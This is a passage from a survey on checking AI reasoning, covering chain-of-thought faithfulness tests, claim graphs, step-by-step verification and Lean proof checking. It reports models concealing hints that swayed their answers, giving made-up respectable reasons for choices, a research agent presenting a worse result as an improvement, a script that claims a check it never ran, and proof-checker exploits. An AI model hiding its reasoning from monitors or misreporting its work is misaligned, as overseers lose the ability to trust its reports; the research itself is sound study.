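Another approach, used in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), is to remove one retrieved document at a time and rerun the model to see how the answer changes. *ProvenAI* scores each document's influence from 0 to 1, with 80% of the score based on changes in the answer's wording and 20% on changes in its citations. It then uses this score and whether the answer cited the document to label the document as used, cited but weak, uncited but influential, or low influence.

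In the one worked example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the right two documents. Of the ten documents the model received, the test classed one as used, one as cited but weak, seven as uncited but influential, and one as low influence.

The evidence for this striking result is weak. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so no document can have scored much below 0.7. Removing almost any document apparently made the model reword its whole response, and removing the "weak" source changed the response only slightly less than removing the others. The threshold is also normally the median score, so at least half of the documents count as influential even if the differences are tiny. Faizan and Alharthi switched the test off for their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about 11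 runs per question, so they have no estimate of how common the problem is.

Removing a source can also fail to show that the model relied on it. If two documents contain the date, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model relied on both. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a weak way to identify answers given from memory, with scores between 0.54 and 0.67 on the same scale.

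*Attention Deficits in Language Models* describes a version for individual reasoning steps. Each step cites particular spans of text and may state a confidence. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that the text entails the step, first with the cited spans blanked out (p₀) and then with the full text (p₁). The test then compares the information needed to justify the stated confidence c with the information that the evidence supplied:

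- required bits = D(c‖p₀)
- observed bits = D(p₁‖p₀)

where D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a standard measure of how far one probability is from another.

Suppose a model states a step with 90% confidence. The verifier gives the step 20% with the evidence blanked out and 60% with it restored. Justifying the stated confidence takes 0.9 × log₂(4.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.125) = 1.65 bits. The evidence supplies only 0.6 × log₂(3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.5) = 0.55 bits, enough to justify 60% confidence, so the test flags the step. The formula doesn't distinguish increases in the verifier's estimate from decreases, so evidence that sharply lowers the estimate can also supply many bits. A separate check for contradiction has to catch those cases.

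On a set of reading-comprehension questions, only 21% of the answers had reasoning that passed the test. Of those, 83% were correct, compared with 62% of the flagged answers, so the test can help find doubtful answers. But both probabilities come from the verifier, so the test measures how much the evidence matters to the verifier and can't establish whether the original model used it. A model could still choose an answer first and then write steps that pass.

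### Does the trace mention what changed the answer?

Most experiments on written reasoning add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

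In 2025, Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, with six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from an expert or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, a judge model read the trace to see whether it acknowledged the hint. Of these traces, 70% did, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 36% when the model was told it had chosen the same option before.

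These percentages depend heavily on how the test is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. Classifying the same traces differently raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. The ranking of models within one study is probably more informative than any single figure.

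Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to examine one option more closely, and the reasons in the trace might then be the ones that determined its answer. That trace would be incomplete but not invented. A model may also mention a hint while double-checking an answer that the hint didn't affect.

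### Traces are more informative when the model needs them

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written working, that working has to appear in the trace, which limits how much the trace can leave out. If the model can reach an answer without writing anything down, the reasoning it shows may be a justification added afterwards.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with two kinds of hint. A simple hint gave a wrong answer directly, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer without any hint.

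For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and about 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always acknowledged them in its trace. This is good evidence that traces reveal more when the model has to do substantial work. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that can't decode a complex hint without writing out the reasoning from one that rejects the hint once it has to reason about it.

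Which tasks count as hard also depends on the model. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. If stronger models can do more without written reasoning, the protection that Emmons and colleagues describe will cover fewer tasks over time.

Even when models could decode a complex hint without written reasoning, they followed it silently at most 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made models habitually explain themselves, and warn that training a model to satisfy someone who monitors its reasoning could remove the habit. They also tracked one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. After the stage that teaches a model to prefer some responses over others, OLMo-3 followed simple hints less often but concealed them more. It tended to write a new argument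 for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

### Does the answer change when somebody alters a step?

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. If the model carried the error through to a wrong answer, the written step had mattered.

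Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, carried the error through in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between these sets, so Jia and Mu also ran matched tests. Changing a number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often on hard arithmetic as on school mathematics, so the gap comes mainly from task difficulty. A second small model showed the same pattern, while one trained specifically for reasoning carried through fewer errors overall.

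Jia and Mu go too far in concluding that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks, so a monitor can learn nothing from the trace. A model that reads a wrong sum and uses the right one may have noticed and corrected the mistake rather than ignored the text. The experiment can't easily distinguish these cases. The share of recoveries classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge model. The finding that hard tasks make models follow their written steps more closely doesn't depend on that distinction.

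Some of a long reasoning trace may have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted new thoughts rather than errors into models' reasoning. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and added a direct instruction to the reasoning to leave out the obvious choice, in this case Einstein. The obvious choice appeared more than 99% of the time without the instruction, and adding it lowered that share by 56 to 93 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of commands in a trace than about the effect of ordinary reasoning steps.

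The researchers then asked the models why Einstein was missing. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the models' answers disclosed it in only 1% to 18% of cases. The other answers gave a made-up but more respectable reason, such as including a wider range of fields. Milder inserted reasons were disclosed more often, in 14% to 71% of cases. Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for reading its trace.

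Looking inside the model can provide more direct evidence, but so far it hasn't settled much. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied an open DeepSeek model looking for security flaws in code. They found an internal pattern associated with traces that identify a flaw, then suppressed it. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This suggests the pattern has some influence on the answer, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

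### When the provider shows only a summary

Nearly all of these experiments on altered steps need the raw trace, because the experimenter has to change a step and make the model continue. Outsiders can't get the raw trace for many leading models, and Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason.

Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation the user sees. Each level can lose information from the one before. A summary may leave out doubts, false starts and corrections, which readers need to judge the model's confidence. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that aren't in the trace. Li and colleagues argue that these risks exist but don't measure them.

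In Young's results, about 87.5% of the traces from the 12 open models contained words referring to the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Both comparisons come from a crude keyword search, but the gap is far too large for search errors to explain all of it. Someone who sees only the answer would usually not know that a hint was involved. Where a summary would fall between the trace and the answer is unknown.

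Summaries also make experiments on closed models harder to interpret. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists GPT-5.5 among the models that expose only summaries. If Dhoot and colleagues relied on those summaries, some of the hints that GPT-5.5 seemed to leave out may have been in its raw trace. The summariser's omissions could then partly explain why GPT-5.5 ranked last of the eleven models for disclosing hints. Similarly, even if hard problems do force a model to show its working, this protects only people who can read the working itself.

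Outsiders can still test how the model responds to different inputs without seeing its reasoning. For example, a customer who supplies the documents can change a date in them and ask again. This is much harder when the provider's search tool chooses the sources, because the customer can't edit what the model reads.

### Is a sound argument enough?

A natural reply is that an argument can be judged on its merits, however the model produced it. Mathematicians don't reject a proof because its author guessed the result before finding the proof. If a reader can check every premise and step, knowing how the model arrived at them adds nothing to the case for the conclusion.

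For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agent read a number in the cited paper or remembered it. Someone who only wants to know whether the baseline scores 52.3 can open the paper and check. A reliable paper is good evidence for the number either way, so Abbas and colleagues' view that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce seems too strong. But the reader can't infer from a matching passage that the agent weighed its sources. An agent that settles on an answer and then looks for a match will find one whenever one exists, so the match doesn't show that a conflicting source would have changed its answer.

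The reply doesn't work when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a customer-service chatbot learned a company's old refund policy in training, and the company then gives it a new one. While the policies agree, it matters little in practice which one the chatbot uses. Once they differ, an answer from memory is wrong, and the company needs to know in advance how often the chatbot will give one. The value substitution test closely imitates this situation.

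It also fails for decisions that require weighing reasons for and against. A model that recommends rejecting a loan might list three true and relevant facts about the applicant, even though the applicant's surname made the difference. Checking those facts wouldn't reveal the surname's influence, because they don't make rejection the only reasonable outcome. The model might have found three equally good facts in favour of approval. Someone investigating discrimination would have to change the surname and see whether the recommendation changes.

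A trace can help people monitor a model for misconduct without fully explaining the model's reasoning, as long as it contains signs of the behaviour they are looking for. Li and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that a monitor can detect the behaviour. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly identified which answers an appeal to authority had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have added nothing.

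Even when only the merits matter, someone has to be able to judge them. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where the documents are complicated enough that readers may struggle to tell whether a source supports a claim. In the security study by Li and colleagues, three language models judged analyses of code. They were given the correct answer, but they marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

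## Can the argument be written as a graph of claims and checked step by step?

Checking claims one at a time can miss a flaw in how they fit together. The reported gain of 5.8 points on MATH depends on two scores, and the gain can be wrong even if both scores are right. A claim graph is a network of claims and pieces of evidence, with links showing which ones support, contradict or depend on others. A checker can examine each link separately and, if one fails, see which conclusions depend on it.

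### The six parts of a claim graph

Qian and Ge define a claim graph as A = (C, E, L, D, P, M). The table explains each part using their example.

| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C, claims | Statements small enough to check one at a time, with any remaining risks | c₁: the method scores 58.1; c₂: the baseline scores 52.3; c₃: the gain is 5.8 |
| E, evidence | Specific passages, outputs or log lines, with their source and date | e₁: a result of 0.581; e₂: a result of 0.523; e₃ and e₄: the settings showing which test set each system used; e₅: identifiers for the run and the code version |
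| L, evidence links | Links from claims to evidence, marked as support, contradiction, context or replacement by newer evidence | e₁ supports c₁; e₂ supports c₂ |
| D, claim dependencies | Links between claims, marked as prerequisite, comparison or aggregation | c₃ compares c₁ with c₂ |
| P, process records | Tool calls, changes to the data, settings and logs | The records of the evaluation runs |
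| M, checking costs | The cost of building the graph, of running the checks, and of finding out whether the checks are reliable | About three seconds to compare the settings; about 40 minutes on a graphics processor to rerun the method |

Each entry in L names a claim, a piece of evidence and the type of link, such as (c₁, e₁, support). Entries in D have the same form but join two claims. If e₁ came from a different run, c₁ loses its evidence, and c₃ fails too because it depends on c₁.

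The resources in M can have different units, such as hours of expert time and minutes of computing, so Qian and Ge give the auditor a separate budget for each kind instead of adding them up.

### Why the two scores can't be compared

Suppose the auditor has only enough resources to open five pieces of evidence or rerun the method once. Qian and Ge's auditor starts with the checks that take the fewest resources. The logged results of 0.581 and 0.523 match the reported scores. But the settings show that the method ran on a test set called "test", while the baseline ran on "test_v1", an outdated or mismatched version. Because the two systems answered different sets of questions, the difference between their scores doesn't measure an improvement. Claims c₁ and c₂ pass the audit, and c₃ fails.

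Rerunning the method would not have revealed that the two scores come from different test sets. The rerun would use the method's own settings and produce about 58.1 again, confirming a score that was reported correctly. Rerunning the baseline with its saved settings would only confirm that it scores 52.3 on the old test set. The auditor would have to run the baseline on the method's test set, and would have little reason to do that before noticing the mismatch.

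The example favours Qian and Ge's approach because somebody recorded which test set the baseline used, and the audit would not work without that record. The auditor must also know that a fair comparison uses the same test set for both sides. The graph helps by marking c₃ as a comparison, so an auditor can apply the same check to every comparison. The different names are only a warning sign, since somebody might have renamed the file without changing the questions. A careful auditor would compare the files.

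### Where the graph comes from

One way to get a graph is to extract it from finished text. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators marked up 31 long reasoning traces, using 14 types of link for relations such as inference, verification and backtracking. Their agreement on the links had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model tested scored only 0.65 out of 1 at finding and labelling the same links. Errors in automatic extraction can mislead a checker, because a missed link hides a dependency and an invented one can make a claim look supported.

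Extraction can also drop qualifications. If a program shortens "the method scores 58.1 on test" to "the method scores 58.1", and does the same for the baseline, the claims no longer show that the test sets differ, so the comparison looks sound in the graph.

An extracted graph also describes how the argument reads, which may differ from how the model produced it. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a causal measure of how much the probabilities of a later step change when the model can't access an earlier one. On competition mathematics, this measure predicted the links in the text little better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it. A link from a premise to a conclusion is therefore poor evidence that the premise influenced the model.

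The model can also write the graph along with its answer, listing the premises of each step, so nobody has to guess the intended structure afterwards. But the model can list premises it didn't use, leave out an assumption it did use, or shape the graph to pass the check.

Software can also record the graph while the agent works, and researchers sometimes draw graphs from the logs of agents' sessions. Recording is the best way to establish which program produced a number, but it captures only the operations the software monitors. It can capture that an evaluation script printed 0.581, but not why the agent thinks this shows an improvement. The agent still has to write that reason, so practical systems tend to combine recording with premises the agent declares.

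### Checking each step against its premises

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, use a graph to check reasoning as follows:

1. They represent the premises and steps as nodes and link each step to the premises it uses.
2. They put the steps in an order where every step comes after its premises.
3. A language model judges whether each step follows from premises that have already passed.
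4. The check stops at the first step that fails.

A step passes only if all its premises have passed and the model judges that it follows from them. The links between claims can't form a circle, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

The first test used triangles of sums. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each later row contains the sums of neighbouring pairs from the row before, until one number remains. A triangle that starts with eight numbers requires 28 additions. Each triangle had a 50% chance of containing one wrong digit. The score combines the share of correct triangles that the model accepted with the share of incorrect triangles in which it found the first error.

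On the largest triangles, the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 out of 100 when it judged the whole triangle at once, and 98.1 when it judged each addition separately. With a single addition, the two methods scored about the same. A calculator would be more reliable than either, so this is mainly evidence that language models overlook errors when they check many steps together.

The second test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions written by language models, in which people had marked the first wrong step. In ordinary prose it is hard to tell which earlier statements a paragraph relies on, so Fang and colleagues checked one paragraph at a time and gave the model all the earlier paragraphs that had passed. This reduces the graph to a straight line, but the method still worked better than judging whole solutions at once. On Olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from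 35.9 to 65.2.

The paragraph method also did better than PARC, which tries to identify the exact premises of each step. On problems from MATH, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.7 with the paragraph method and 66.5 with PARC. For ordinary prose, then, most of the benefit seems to come from checking small pieces, and a detailed map of the premises may add little if it contains mistakes. Some of the benefit may also come from extra computation, because the model runs once for every paragraph.

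Checking reasoning step by step can find more errors but also reject more sound reasoning. When Llama-3.3-70B checked MATH solutions paragraph by paragraph, it found the first error in 65.1% of faulty solutions, up from 38.4%, but accepted only 79.3% of sound ones, down from 93.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B, both shares rose. If 90 of 100 solutions were sound, Llama would find about three more errors and wrongly reject about 12 more sound solutions. If only 50 were sound, it would find about 13 more errors and wrongly reject about seven more sound solutions. So the value of step checking depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do.

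### Twenty steps at 95%

Small error rates compound in a long argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound. The probability that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that probability to reach 90%, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of being sound.

The same arithmetic applies to the checker. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 64% of sound 20-step arguments. This may partly explain why Llama rejected more sound solutions when it checked them in pieces.

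Errors in real arguments are rarely independent. A model that misreads a definition may repeat the mistake in every step that uses it. When errors cluster in a few arguments this way, more than 36% of arguments contain no errors. If we know only that each step is sound 95% of the time, the share of fully sound arguments could be anything from 0% to 95%. It is 0% if every argument contains exactly one bad step, and 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of arguments. The 36% figure holds even without independence if 0.95 is the probability that a step is sound given that every earlier step was.

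A wrong step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues used their graphs to follow errors through reasoning models' traces. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into an incorrect one. So even if the probability that every step is sound is 36%, the answer may be correct much more often.

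A language model drew most of the links behind these figures, and any link it missed could make a harmful error look harmless. Still, the finding suggests that a checker that rejects a trace at its first wrong step will reject many traces whose answers don't depend on that step. With a reliable graph, the checker could instead work backwards from the answer and check only the steps that lead to it.

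### Building the graph while analysing data

In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to build a claim graph while it analyses data with Python code. In one example, the agent must decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 units, uses 30 a day and must wait six days for a delivery. The code calculates that A will run out after four days, two days before the delivery, while the other warehouses have enough stock to last.

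The agent then turns the results into claims with an operation called "bind". It writes a sentence with gaps, and the software fills them with values from the program's variables. A second operation, "infer", adds the conclusion that A should come first and lists the claims it is based on. A reviewer who disagrees can check whether the problem is in the calculation, the wording of a claim or the final inference.

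Jin and colleagues store the claims, the values bound to them, the original data and the code in the order it ran. They chose not to store a full graph of the dependencies between variables because Python programs can change data in ways that are hard to track. A reviewer may therefore have to rerun part of the code to find out how a number was calculated.

The system achieved a grounding rate of 87.61% across four sets of data-analysis tasks. This rate is the share of claims in the final answers that a language model judges to be supported by evidence. A language model first splits each answer into claims. For each claim, a program selects the most similar entries from the evidence that the system makes available, and a language model judges whether they support the claim.

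For this system, the available evidence is the set of claims in its own graph, so a high grounding rate means that the final answer stays close to the graph. The graph's claims could still be false or misdescribe the data, and the answer could leave out something important. One partly trained version had a grounding rate of 95.01% but scored only 6.22 out of 100 on TableBench, a set of questions about tables.

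The best ordinary agent in the comparison used GPT-5.4 and had a grounding rate of 78.52%, about nine points lower. (The 14-point lead reported in the paper is over Claude 4.5 Opus.) For ordinary agents, the evidence was the full transcript of their reasoning, code and outputs. Matching an answer to a short list of finished sentences is probably easier than matching it to a long transcript, so some of the nine points may come from the format of the evidence.

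Rewarding correct answers alone didn't teach the model to leave good evidence. A final stage of training that rewarded only the answer lowered the grounding rate from 85.29% to 76.46%. When the researchers also rewarded sound inferences and code that ran without errors, the rate rose to 87.61%.

### A valid graph with a false claim

One of the example reports in *VeriGraph* appears to contain an error that its graph doesn't show. The report analyses card payments, and one of its claims is that fee rates range from 10% to 99%. The agent took these numbers from a column called "rate" in data from the *DABstep* benchmark (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025). According to the data's field description, reproduced in *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025), the fee is the rate multiplied by the transaction value and divided by 10,000. Rates of 10 and 99 are therefore 0.1% and 0.99%.

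If that reading is right, the claim overstates the fees a hundredfold. The numbers come from the data and the variable is correctly linked to the claim, so the only error is the percent sign. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that "bind" establishes where a value came from but can't guarantee that the sentence describes it correctly. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to read the documentation or notice that a 99% card fee is implausible.

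The same report shows how a graph can make evidence look more varied than it is. The agent concludes that fraud risk is concentrated in a few places and supports this with three findings. The dispute rate was 42.28% for payments with authorisation code G, 10.65% for credit cards, and 10% for one merchant's payments through one card network. The agent describes these as independent signs of risk.

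But the report also finds almost no disputes under any other code and none on payments made without a credit card. The first two findings therefore describe almost exactly the same disputed payments, and the third describes some of them again. All three links to the conclusion draw on the same disputes, which shows why the number of links into a claim is a poor measure of how strong its support is.

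### Measuring how easy a report is to audit

Qian and Ge's example has a real counterpart in The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system tried to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network and reported that it had improved efficiency. Its results showed that the new method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Accuracy had risen, and the system presented that as the improvement. Independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened.

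Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, a set of four measures meant to make such problems easier to find. The measures use a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and those steps to claims.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source entails the claim ÷ all citations |
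| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the agent reports ÷ all contradictions between its sources |
| Audit effort | The average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

Rasheed and colleagues propose the measures and illustrate them with a constructed example of three claims and four sources. In it, an agent that hides its reasoning scores 0.33 on coverage, 0.25 on soundness and 0 on contradictions, while one that provides a graph scores 1.0 on all three. Because the example is constructed, these scores are not evidence about real agents. The paper also explains the 0.25 inconsistently, in one place as a share of citations and in another as a share of claims with complete paths.

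More evidence is available on some individual measures. Provenance soundness is nearly the same as citation precision, which several audits of deep research agents have measured. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators spent about 10 minutes on each sentence, which gives a rough idea of audit effort.

The first three measures could miss that the 5.8-point gain compares scores from different test sets. Each score has a complete path to a log line that supports it, and subtracting one score from the other gives the gain. The log lines don't contradict each other, since each correctly records a separate result. The flawed report could therefore get full marks unless somebody also checks whether the comparison is fair.

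Another weakness of contradiction transparency is that it counts only contradictions among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that finds only sources on one side has nothing to disclose. Calculating the measure also requires someone to compare the sources and list every contradiction.

Audit effort is probably the most useful of the four because it measures the work a reviewer has to do. But Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. An agent could lower that estimate by leaving out steps, which would make the claim harder to check. They also define a report as auditable only if verifying it takes far less effort than producing it. Taken literally, this would make reports less auditable whenever agents became faster at writing them, even if the reports didn't change. A better definition would compare the effort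 of verifying a report with the effort a person would need to do the research from scratch.

### Why no strict rule can handle missing evidence

All these methods have to decide what to do with a claim that has no path back to the evidence. The claim may be false, or the search may have missed the evidence for it. Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that no rule can always get this right if it looks only at the available evidence and either keeps or rejects each chain of reasoning.

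Their example is the question of when the baseball team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. A model reasons that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants and that the Giants last won in 2014. The evidence graph links Lou Seal to the Giants but has no information about when they won.

The checker could find this evidence in two different cases. Either the Giants last won in 2014 and the search missed that fact, or they last won in a different year. Because the evidence is the same, the rule must give the same verdict in both cases. Keeping the chain would accept a false claim in the second case, while rejecting it would discard a true claim in the first. No strict rule can therefore reject every false unsupported chain while keeping every true one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of keeping the chain would be the same in both cases.

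This simple proof rules out building a better checker as a solution. A better model would face the same problem if it worked from the same evidence. Finding more evidence does help, and any knowledge the model brought of its own would count as extra evidence.

The result is about whether a claim is true, so a strict rule can still correctly judge whether the evidence supports it. The evidence doesn't support the 2014 claim in either world. Li and Song distinguish such unsupported claims from contradicted ones and from claims the graph's vocabulary can't express. For an unsupported claim, they recommend searching again, verifying it another way or declining to answer.

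The longer a chain is, the more likely the search is to miss one of its links. If a chain needs five links and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds all five only 59% of the time. A rule that requires a complete path would then reject 41% of true five-link chains, except where another path supported the claim. The real figure could be quite different, because search failures tend to occur together. For example, a system that fails to recognise a team's name may miss every fact about that team.

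Li and Song suggest lowering the weight of unsupported chains without removing them. Each chain receives a weight proportional to

p × e^(−λE)

where p is the probability that the model gave the chain, E measures how badly the chain fits the evidence, and λ sets how much the evidence counts. Suppose a model gives an unsupported chain a probability of 80% and a supported one 20%, and the penalty divides the first chain's weight by 10. The weights become 0.08 and 0.20, so the unsupported chain keeps a probability of about 29%. A strict rule would reduce it to zero, and no later evidence could bring it back.

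This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate next, but the proof still applies. The unsupported chain receives 29% whether it is true or false. The figure also depends on the model's initial confidence, which may be badly mistaken.

Strict rules work when the evidence is known to be complete. If software logs every evaluation run and nobody can delete an entry, a missing entry shows that the run didn't happen. Web search results are almost never known to be complete.

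## When can a proof checker or another exact test do the checking?

Some answers include all the evidence needed to check them. If a model says that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97, a reader can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the model, looking up a source or knowing how the model found the factors. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate. A certificate can be very hard to find, but a short, trustworthy program can check it.

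### Answers that are easy to check

Many logic puzzles have certificates too. Suppose three statements x, y and z must meet these conditions:

- x or y is true
- x is false or z is true
- y is false or z is false

Suppose a model answers that x and z are true and y is false. Anyone can substitute these values and see that all the conditions hold. A puzzle with 300 true-or-false statements has 2³⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to try, but checking a proposed answer takes only one pass through the conditions.

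Certifying that a puzzle has no solution is harder, because no single assignment can show that. The solving program has to supply a proof instead, which can be extremely long.

Prime numbers raise a similar problem, since two factors show that a number isn't prime but it is less obvious what would show that it is. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, describe a dialogue in which Claude solved this for N = 474,397,531 with a Pratt certificate, a method from 1975. The certificate consists of the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a number a = 46,305,020. A checker confirms that

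- a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N
- a^((N−1)/p) doesn't leave remainder 1 for p = 2, 3, 5 or 251.

Together these facts mean that the powers of a leave N − 1 different remainders when divided by N, none of which shares a factor with N. If N had a divisor other than 1 and itself, at most N − 2 such remainders could exist, so N must be prime.

The check computes five powers, each needing a few dozen multiplications. For a number this small, the certificate saves little time, because a computer can try every possible divisor up to 21,781 in a fraction of a second. Trial division would take far too long for numbers with hundreds of digits, but checking a certificate is still fast.

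### From certificates to defensible arguments

Bowers and Ludäscher want AI systems to give every answer with an evidence structure, meaning whatever kind of evidence lets people in the relevant field check the answer independently. Their examples range from arithmetic to law.

| Evidence | How to check it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A program that tries every divisor | Read the code and run it | The number is prime, if the code is right |
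| A Pratt certificate | Compute five powers | The number is prime, given the theorem behind the method |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| A graph of legal arguments | Compare it with the briefs and compute which arguments survive attack | The position is defensible |

The legal example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights tester could sue a hotel over its booking website when she never intended to stay there. A language model read four briefs and produced a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 attack links and 40 support links. A program can confirm that every link joins two arguments in the file, but someone who knows the law has to read the briefs to decide whether one argument rebuts another.

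The model also wrote a script to test the graph. One part of the script prints a tick and a message that the arguments are in a consistent chronological order, but the code before it never compares dates, so someone who saw only the output would think the order had been tested. Bowers and Ludäscher hint at this problem by inviting readers to decide whether to trust the script.

The model then called the case close because it had extracted 19 arguments against the tester and 21 for her from the two sides' briefs. If it had split one of the hotel's arguments into three, the totals would have been 21 each, without any change in the law.

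### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. It is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, partly because its large library, Mathlib, already contains much of the mathematics they need (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

In the proof assistant Lean, a user writes a statement and a series of commands for proving it. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof. A small core program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The author's name and any explanation in English don't affect the result, so fluent writing can't make up for a gap in the proof.

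The kernel can still have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account of one. Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, with AI assistance and published it on 25 July 2026. Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

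A second checker written by other people gives some protection. According to the Lean release notes (2026), nanoda, an independent checker, didn't share this bug. But Kumar showed that one file could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. Exploiting the kernel bug took deliberately crafted code, so an honest mistake is unlikely to get past the kernel this way. But a model trained to get proofs past the checker might find such exploits, which is a good reason to use several checkers.

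In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof. He is right that most readers rely on the people who built the checker. But the checker is a better authority than an expert's word, because other people can run the same check and look for bugs.

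### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

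About 45% of OpenAI's math manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI had already warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

The three withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean made a difference. They all came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error would probably have been in one of those even if Lean had no effect. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel wouldn't accept a proof with a step that depended on the wrong sign.

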